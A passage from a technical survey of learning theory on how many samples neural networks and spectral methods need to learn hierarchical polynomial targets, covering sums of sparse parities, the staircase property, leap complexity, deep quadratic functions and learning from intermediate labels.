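This also works for p² − 1, which gives the same labels for p and −p. Each middle neuron receives a multiple of p itself with a random sign, and the output layer can combine these into any polynomial of p. A polynomial fit of degree 2k, by contrast, yields only p².

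Fu and colleagues consider d⁴ samples nearly optimal for methods that learn the features in a single step, because the features first appear in the degree-4 part of the target. They suggest that using several steps might reduce the number of samples to d².

The guarantee requires very large networks and very high-dimensional inputs. The first layer needs more than d⁶ neurons, and the error bound includes the term r^(q+2)/d^(1/6). For three features (r = 3) and q = 4, this term doesn't fall below 1 until d is about 10¹⁷, ignoring constants.

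The simulations look much better than these bounds. With 20,000 first-layer neurons, three features and q = 4, the error curves for d = 8, 16 and 32 nearly coincide when plotted against log n/log d, while the curves for a model with fixed random features stay apart. At d = 16, about d⁴ = 65,536 samples are enough to reconstruct all three features accurately. The experiments used no more samples than this, which is only about d^3.2 at d = 32, so they don't directly test the d⁴ prediction at the largest dimension.

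### Features with random coefficients

A polynomial can also satisfy the contraction condition without having any blocks. Tabanelli and colleagues draw every coefficient of each hidden feature independently from a Gaussian distribution, which makes the contractions vanish with high probability. Their spectral method for learning d^ε such features, and the quadratic form and link on top of them, has five steps:

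1. For a given degree k, compute the list φ(x) of all D = C(d + k − 1, k) normalized Hermite products for each input.
2. Average y · (φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ − I)/√2 over the samples. This gives a D × D matrix.
3. Repeat both steps for k = 1, 2, and so on, and choose the smallest k for which a few eigenvalues stand clear of the rest. The projections of φ(x) onto their eigenvectors are the estimated features.
4. Form the same kind of matrix from the estimated features. It estimates the quadratic form that combines them into one number.
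5. Fit the labels as a function of that number by kernel regression.

The hidden features contribute d^ε eigenvalues of order d^(−ε/2) to the matrix, while the noise has eigenvalues of order √(d^k/n), where n is the number of samples. The feature eigenvalues are therefore larger than the noise once n exceeds about d^(k+ε).

The proved part of this argument shows that the matrix takes nearly the right values along the directions of the true features. The proof covers ε below 1/3 in the November 2026 version and ε below 1/2 in an earlier one. It doesn't rule out that some other direction also produces a large eigenvalue, so the recovery of the features remains a conjecture.

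The simulations with k = 2 and √d features lie outside the proved range, since ε = 1/2. They use the identity link and d between 80 and 140. The observed threshold of d^2.5 samples is about 57,000 at d = 80, whereas a fixed kernel learns this target with on the order of d⁴ samples, or about 41 million. At d = 100 with a million samples, exactly ten eigenvalues are separated from the rest, matching the number of features. However, d varies by a factor of only 1.75, which is too little to determine the exponent precisely.

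For k = 3, constants matter more. At d = 50 there are 22,100 Hermite products rather than 50³ = 125,000, so the predicted threshold is about 156,000 samples rather than 50^3.5 ≈ 884,000. The simulations for d = 50, 60 and 70 agree with the corrected threshold.

*Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* proves recovery thresholds for individual features in a related target, where the quadratic form is a weighted sum of squares. Recovering a feature with weight a takes about d^k/a² samples. With d^ε equal weights, a² is d^(−ε), so the requirement is again about d^(k+ε) samples. If the weights fall like i^(−0.4), as in one of the simulations, the twelfth feature needs about seven times as many samples as the first. The features are then recovered one after another, and the total error declines smoothly even though each feature has a sharp threshold. The number of samples needed to find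 a block by correlation screening also scales as the inverse square of its weight.

Tabanelli and colleagues show that if a network receives all the products φ(x) as inputs and starts from small weights, gradient descent begins by repeatedly multiplying the network's first-layer weights by the matrix from step 2 of the spectral algorithm. The single step of Fu and colleagues is one such multiplication, with random neurons in place of the Hermite products. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* makes the same replacement in the spectral algorithm, because a list of Hermite products is partly tailored to targets built from such products.

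Random features and sums of sparse parities both pass the contraction test, but they differ in their number of unknowns. A random feature has about d^k independent coefficients, so learning it from labels of limited precision requires on the order of d^k samples. A sum of sparse parities has only about d²/2 unknowns, even when rotated. A method that relies only on small contractions treats both kinds of feature alike, so it needs as many samples for a cubic made of ten blocks as for an arbitrary cubic.

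### Hidden directions in a smaller subspace

A hidden feature can be much cheaper to learn if it depends on few directions. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (by Dandi, Pesce and colleagues) studies what it calls hierarchical Gaussian targets,

h(x) = g((P(z₁) + … + P(z_m))/√m),

where z₁, …, z_m measure the Gaussian input along m = d^ε unknown perpendicular directions, with ε < 1, and P is a polynomial of degree k. The sum is again nearly Gaussian, but the learner can now simplify the problem in two steps, from d inputs to d^ε directions and then to a single number.

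In the three-layer network, the first layer learns the directions from about d^(1+ε) samples, and the second layer learns the sum from about d^(kε). Learning the link function then takes very few additional samples. The second layer is trained with one large gradient step, corrected for correlations between the first-layer outputs. Without this correction, the analysis gives d^(2kε) samples for the second layer. This doubles the exponent, as in the d⁴ bound instead of d² for a single quadratic feature.

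The example in the paper has g = tanh, ε = 1/2 and a P with parts of degrees 2 and 3. At d = 10,000 there are 100 hidden directions. Ignoring constants, a fixed kernel needs 10⁸ samples for the quadratic part of the target and 10¹² for the cubic part. A two-layer network can find the directions and fit a cubic polynomial in them from a million samples, but the next part of the target has degree 6 in 100 variables and again takes 10¹² samples. A three-layer network can learn the whole target from about a million samples. In the simulations, the kernel method never does better than the quadratic approximation, and the three-layer network with layer-wise training reaches a lower error than the theoretical best for two layers.

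The theorem requires P to have a degree-2 part because the first layer finds the hidden directions from quadratic statistics. The degree-2 part of the target is close to a multiple of z₁² + … + z_m² − m, which identifies the hidden subspace when m < d. Sums of sparse parities with k ≥ 3 have no degree-2 terms.

Here too, the link must have information exponent 1. Dandi and colleagues give a label that violates this condition, sign(h₁h₂h₃), where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are three hidden features of this kind. The label is the parity of three signs, so no single feature is correlated with it. They expect reusing examples to relax the condition, as it does for targets that depend on a few directions. The gain would probably be limited in this case, because the label takes only two values.

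## Is a sum of sparse parities itself hierarchical, and what happens with more levels?

Suppose a learner with 30 inputs looks for the terms of its target one at a time. If the target is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the learner tests each input and finds x₁. It then tests the product of x₁ with each of the other 29 inputs and finds x₁x₂. Finally, it tests the product of x₁x₂ with each of the remaining 28 and finds x₁x₂x₃, for a total of 87 tests. If the target is instead a sum of ten parities on disjoint blocks of three inputs, the learner has to start with all 4,060 triples, and finding the block {1, 2, 3} only shortens the list to 2,925.

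The polynomial p on its own therefore has no hierarchy. Only the link function adds a second level. A learner that already has the blocks can combine them to form the 120 nine-variable products in p³ instead of searching for those products.

### The staircase property

*The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) gives a precise condition for the easy case. A function of ±1 inputs has the staircase property if every term with two or more variables contains another of its terms with exactly one variable fewer. Several terms may extend the same smaller term, as in x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃. A sum of triples lacks this property, because removing a variable from x₁x₂x₃ leaves a pair, and p contains no pairs.

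They prove that a suitable network learns every function with this property. The number of examples and the running time are polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of terms, the required accuracy and a limit M, where every non-zero coefficient is between 1/M and M in size. The terms can be very long.

Each neuron in the network squares a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. The connections are random and so sparse that a neuron almost never receives more than two non-zero signals. Two signals a and b with values ±1 satisfy

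ab = (a + b)²/2 − 1,

so one neuron can compute the product of the two signals it receives.

Training starts with all weights at 0 and proceeds one neuron at a time, layer by layer. For the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, a neuron that receives x₂ and the constant 1 stays at zero, because x₂ is uncorrelated with the target. A neuron that receives x₁ and the constant learns x₁. This leaves x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ to explain, and a later neuron that receives the learned x₁ and the input x₂ learns their product. The last term is learned in the same way.

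Since each neuron multiplies earlier outputs, small errors could grow exponentially with depth. The proof prevents this by penalizing weights on earlier neurons more heavily than weights on the raw inputs, which are free of error. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that training all layers together would make the heavier penalty unnecessary, because the later layers would help correct the earlier ones.

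Their experiment used a more ordinary network, a five-layer ReLU residual network with width 40 and thirty inputs, trained by stochastic gradient descent. It learned the ten-term staircase from x₁ up to x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ almost perfectly, and the terms appeared in its output in order of length. The same network made no progress when the target was x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ alone.

### Measuring the steps

The leap, which counts the new variables a learner must find at once, is 1 for the staircase and k for a sum of disjoint blocks. The leap of p³ is also k, because its longer terms introduce no new variables once the learner has found the blocks. But p² − 1 has no terms of degree k, so its leap is 2k.

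For targets with a fixed number of relevant variables, *The merged-staircase property* (2022) shows that leap 1 is necessary and nearly sufficient for a two-layer network to learn in a number of steps proportional to d. Sufficiency may fail for exceptional combinations of coefficients. The class of leap-1 targets is slightly larger than the class with the staircase property. For example, it includes x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where the last term adds one new variable to two that come from separate terms.

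Adding a single term can make a target much easier to learn. According to the conjecture in Abbe and colleagues' 2023 paper on the leap, a product of six variables takes about d⁵ steps to learn, but adding the product of the first three to the target reduces this to about d². At d = 30, ignoring constants, the number of steps falls from 24.3 million to 900.

They also trained a two-layer network on

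x₁ + x₁x₂⋯x₅ + x₁x₂⋯x₉ + x₁x₂⋯x₁₄

with d = 100. The four terms introduce one, four, four and five new variables. The test error fell in stages separated by long plateaus, and the network found the terms in order, after roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps.

When the number of relevant variables grows, a small leap no longer guarantees that a target is easy to learn. In *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, Ren and colleagues give the example of x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d plus the product of an unknown half of the variables. The leap is 1 because the single-variable terms introduce every variable. But those terms provide no information about which half is in the product, and at d = 30 there are 155,117,520 possibilities. A useful hierarchy must therefore also limit how many earlier terms a new term combines.

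### A sum of sparse parities at every level

The main example in that paper is the *deep quadratic function*. For eight inputs it is

f(x) = (1/√3) · [(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈)/2 + (x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈)/√2 + x₁x₂⋯x₈].

The three parts inside the square brackets are sums of sparse parities over blocks of two, four and eight variables respectively, and each part has variance 1. The parity of each block of four is the product of the parities of two pairs, and the parity of the block of eight is the product of the parities of the two blocks of four. With d inputs, where d is a power of 2, there are log₂ d levels, and each accounts for an equal share of the variance.

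The learner doesn't know the pairing at any level. For d = 8, there are 105 ways to split the inputs into four pairs and 3 ways to combine those pairs into two groups of four inputs, so there are 315 such functions.

Once the learner has the pairs, the rest of the problem has the same form as the original, with one level fewer. The values x₁x₂, x₃x₄, x₅x₆ and x₇x₈ are four independent fair signs, and the remaining terms of f form a deep quadratic function of them. Ren and colleagues sketched this argument earlier in 2026, in an appendix to *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models*.

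The full theorem covers a larger class, the *hierarchical staircase functions*. In these, each term is a product of at most D factors, each of which is either an input or a term from an earlier step. Variables that occur twice cancel, so x₁x₂ and x₂x₃ can combine into x₁x₃. The local degree D is 2 for deep quadratic functions. A sum of sparse parities is a trivial member of the class, with D = k, because a single step produces all its blocks.

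A less artificial example is a decision tree in which no variable appears more than once. With h levels, such a tree computes a hierarchical staircase function with local degree 2, at most 4^h terms and coefficients of at least 2^(−h).

### How the network learns one level at a time

The network has one layer for each step, and its trained weights show which products are in the target. Each layer forms all products of at most D inputs and earlier features, fits their weights one at a time on new examples, and drops the products whose weights fall below a threshold. It passes the remaining products and the original inputs to the next layer.

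This is layer-wise coordinate descent. Fitting one weight amounts to measuring the correlation between the product and the part of the label the layer hasn't yet fitted. The procedure therefore removes duplicates. For example, x₁x₂x₃x₄ times x₁x₂ equals x₃x₄. If the layer has already fitted x₃x₄, a second copy has nothing left to fit, so its weight stays close to 0 and the threshold removes it. Without this removal, duplicates would multiply from layer to layer and soon use up the available neurons.

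For the eight-input function, the first layer tests 28 pairs. The four true pairs each have a correlation of 0.29 with the label, and the others have 0. There are then six ways to multiply two of the four true pairs. The two true products each have a correlation of 0.41, and the other four, such as x₁x₂x₅x₆, have 0. The product of the two true four-input products has a correlation of 0.58.

The reduction in tests is much greater at d = 1,024. The learner can go up all ten levels with fewer than 700,000 tests of new products. It never needs to list the 45.5 billion products of four inputs or the about 3 × 10¹⁹ products of eight.

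The theorem guarantees success with high probability. For fixed D, the network size, number of examples and running time are polynomial in d, 1/κ, the depth and the number of terms, where κ is the size of the smallest non-zero coefficient. For a deep quadratic function and a fixed accuracy, the number of examples that suffices per layer grows like d¹⁰, up to logarithmic factors.

Much of this large exponent comes from how the network stores its features. Each feature enters the next layer multiplied by its fitted weight, which can be as small as κ, so a product of D features can have a size of only κ^D, and the fit has to be very precise. If the learner rescaled each feature to ±1 instead, the earlier estimate for correlation screening would apply. At d = 1,024, that estimate is about 770,000 examples for all ten levels together, with a 1% chance of failure.

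The network's design also helps a good deal, since its layers have the products built in and its designer must know D and choose a threshold that depends on κ. Ren and colleagues leave end-to-end training and more standard architectures as open problems.

### What a fixed number of layers cannot do

In a deep quadratic function, terms with at least √d variables account for at least a third of the variance. At d = 1,024 these are the terms with 32 or more variables, which make up six of the ten levels and therefore 60% of the variance. A polynomial of degree below √d captures none of this variance, because products of different sets of variables are uncorrelated.

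The lower bound holds because a network with a fixed number of layers is close to a polynomial of low degree. To prove this, Ren and colleagues replace each activation function with a polynomial that is accurate over the range where the neuron's input usually lies. If the weights are bounded, this range grows only like a power of log d, and so does the degree of the polynomial. Composing the layers multiplies their degrees, but because the number of layers is fixed, the product is still only a power of log d.

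Rare inputs complicate the proof because a high-degree polynomial can become very large outside its range. Ren and colleagues choose the ranges from the last layer back to the first, and make the earlier ones wide enough that these rare inputs contribute almost nothing. The argument fails with log₂ d layers, since even a degree of 2 per layer gives a total degree of 2^(log₂ d) = d.

For large d, every network that meets the conditions has a mean squared error of at least 1/16 on every deep quadratic function, however anyone trains it. The conditions are:

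- The number of layers stays fixed as d grows, and the width is at most polynomial in d.
- The activation functions are smooth, like tanh, the sigmoid, softplus and GELU. The proof doesn't cover ReLU, because of its bend at 0.
- No weight matrix stretches a vector by more than a factor of d^c, where c is a very small constant. With two hidden layers, c has to be below 1/4,096.

For large enough d, the last condition allows any constant factor, and common random initializations satisfy it when neighbouring layers have similar widths. Training could still increase the weights beyond the limit, and then the bound would no longer apply. In fact, large weights remove the need for depth. On ±1 inputs,

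x₁x₂⋯x_d = cos((π/2) · (d − x₁ − x₂ − … − x_d)),

because the bracket with the inputs equals twice the number of −1s. A single neuron with a cosine activation can therefore compute the product of all inputs. Its weight vector has length (π/2)√d, about 50 at d = 1,024. With one such neuron for each term, a single hidden layer represents the whole deep quadratic function exactly.

The theorem thus separates constant from logarithmic depth only for networks with moderate weights. Ren and colleagues convert their trained network into an ordinary layered one with cosine activations, and its weights are also moderate. It has log₂ d + 3 layers, and none of its weight matrices stretches a vector more than fivefold, for any d.

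The bound is also purely asymptotic. With all constants set to 1, the proof for two hidden layers allows a polynomial of degree (ln d)⁶⁰. This falls below √d only when d exceeds 10³⁴⁸, so the theorem implies nothing about networks of practical size.

### Targets with missing levels

The learning procedure needs every level to be in the label. If we delete the pairs from the deep quadratic function with 1,024 inputs, the learner has to search for the fours among 45.5 billion candidates, instead of the 130,816 products of two known pairs. If we keep only the two halves x₁⋯x₅₁₂ and x₅₁₃⋯x₁₀₂₄ and the product of all inputs, there are more than 10³⁰⁶ ways to split the inputs, and the product of all inputs doesn't narrow them down because it is the same for every split.

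A staircase with its lower steps missing is easier to recover. If the longest term contains all d inputs, a learner can start there, leave out one input at a time and test which shorter product occurs in the target, using at most d tests per step. Even so, the 2021 staircase paper conjectures that gradient descent on regular networks (those without a specially designed architecture or initialization) fails when the numbers of missing and remaining steps both grow with d.

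In the extreme case, the label reveals only the final output of the hierarchy. Li and Mossel (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, study trees in which each node applies a function to its own separate set of inputs. They compare the outputs for two versions of the input whose corresponding variables have correlation ρ. If a share ε of a node's variance is nonlinear, and the node is a polynomial in which no variable is squared, the correlation after that node is at most

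(1 − ε)ρ + ερ².

Majority votes of three bits have ε = 1/4, so the correlation falls fairly slowly. For products ε is 1, and with two factors per node the correlation is squared at every level. A correlation of 0.9 drops to 0.81, 0.66 and 0.43 over the three levels of x₁x₂⋯x₈. After ten levels it is about 10⁻⁴⁷.

A function this sensitive to small changes in its input is nearly uncorrelated with all low-degree polynomials. Li and Mossel combine this with an earlier theorem to get a lower bound on the resources noisy gradient descent needs on fully connected networks when half the inputs are irrelevant. The bound is exponential in the number of inputs for nodes with no linear part, such as products, and only polynomial for other nodes.

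Hidden intermediate results are less of an obstacle if each is correlated with the label. In a random hierarchy model, the label is a symbol that random rules expand into s symbols, then each of those into s more, and so on for L levels. The learner sees only the label and the final string, but each group of s neighbouring symbols carries some information about the label. A layer can therefore learn to treat groups that make the same labels likely as equivalent. Under the theorem's conditions, these are the groups that come from the same parent symbol.

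Ren and colleagues prove that a convolutional network with L layers, trained one layer at a time, learns such a model from about m^L examples, where m is the number of rules per symbol. They assume s is known. Earlier work had conjectured that a shallow network needs about m^(s^L) examples. With m = 4, s = 2 and L = 3, the two estimates are 64 and 65,536, ignoring other factors.

Layer-wise training can also fail when only some of the features are hidden. In *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling*, Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) construct a target called a deep staircase. Its label is a function of q + z·s, where q and z depend on one group of quadratic features and s depends on two other groups. Positive and negative values of z balance out, so the average statistics used to train the first layer contain no information about s. A learner that already has z can detect s by multiplying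 the label by z, but z only becomes available in a later layer, after the first layer has finished training.

In Dandi and colleagues' simulations, joint training recovers the hidden features, while layer-wise gradient descent misses them. They also develop a method without gradient descent that passes information from the later layers back to the first. They predict that, with about √d features in each group, learning the visible features takes about d^2.5 samples and learning the hidden ones about d³, although the d³ figure depends on an assumption about the strength of the signal. The network for hierarchical staircase functions instead gives every layer the original inputs, so later layers can still build a feature that the first layer missed.

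### Supplying the intermediate labels

Another solution is to give the learner the intermediate results. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) considers training examples that each have n labels with values ±1. Each first-level label is the sign of a polynomial in the input, and each higher-level label is the sign of a polynomial in lower-level labels. These polynomials have fixed degree and bounded coefficients. The training data doesn't specify which level each label belongs to.

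The eight-input example would have seven labels, one for each of the four pairs, one for each of the two products of four inputs, and one for the product of all eight. Each pair then has a correlation of 1 with its own label, compared with 0.29 in the deep quadratic function, where the learner gets only a weighted sum of the seven values. With separate labels, the lower levels also don't need to occur in the final target. Labels for the intermediate products can guide the network even if the only function of interest is the product of 512 unknown variables out of 1,024.

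Daniely trains a residual network one block at a time, and each block adds a correction to the output of the previous one. Each block's incoming weights stay random, and training changes only its outgoing weights, so each stage is a convex problem, as in the network of Wang and colleagues. The first block learns to predict the labels on the lowest level. Later blocks refine these predictions until they are accurate enough to serve as inputs for the next level.

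For a fixed polynomial degree, the network size, running time and number of examples are polynomial in the number of inputs and labels, the size of the coefficients and the inverse of the error. But the required depth is large. For the eight-input example with 100,000 training examples, the theorem's condition requires several thousand blocks.

The hierarchy can also be much deeper than log₂ d levels. For any Boolean circuit of polynomial size, Daniely constructs a set of labels that includes the circuit's output and that the network can learn efficiently. Without the intermediate labels, we couldn't expect the network to learn the output efficiently, because such a circuit could compute a cryptographic function.

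The extra labels can combine intermediate results instead of giving each one exactly. In one version, a circuit represents the person who labels the data, and each extra label is a majority vote over k randomly chosen gates from one layer. If each layer has d gates, slightly more than k²·d·log N labels per layer are enough to create a learnable hierarchy with high probability, where N is the number of possible inputs. For d Boolean inputs, log N is proportional to d, so this number grows a little faster than k²d².

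Every training example must come with all of its labels. Daniely acknowledges that examples in real data sets usually have only one, so a picture of a dog is labeled "dog" but not "animal", and leaves this case to future work.
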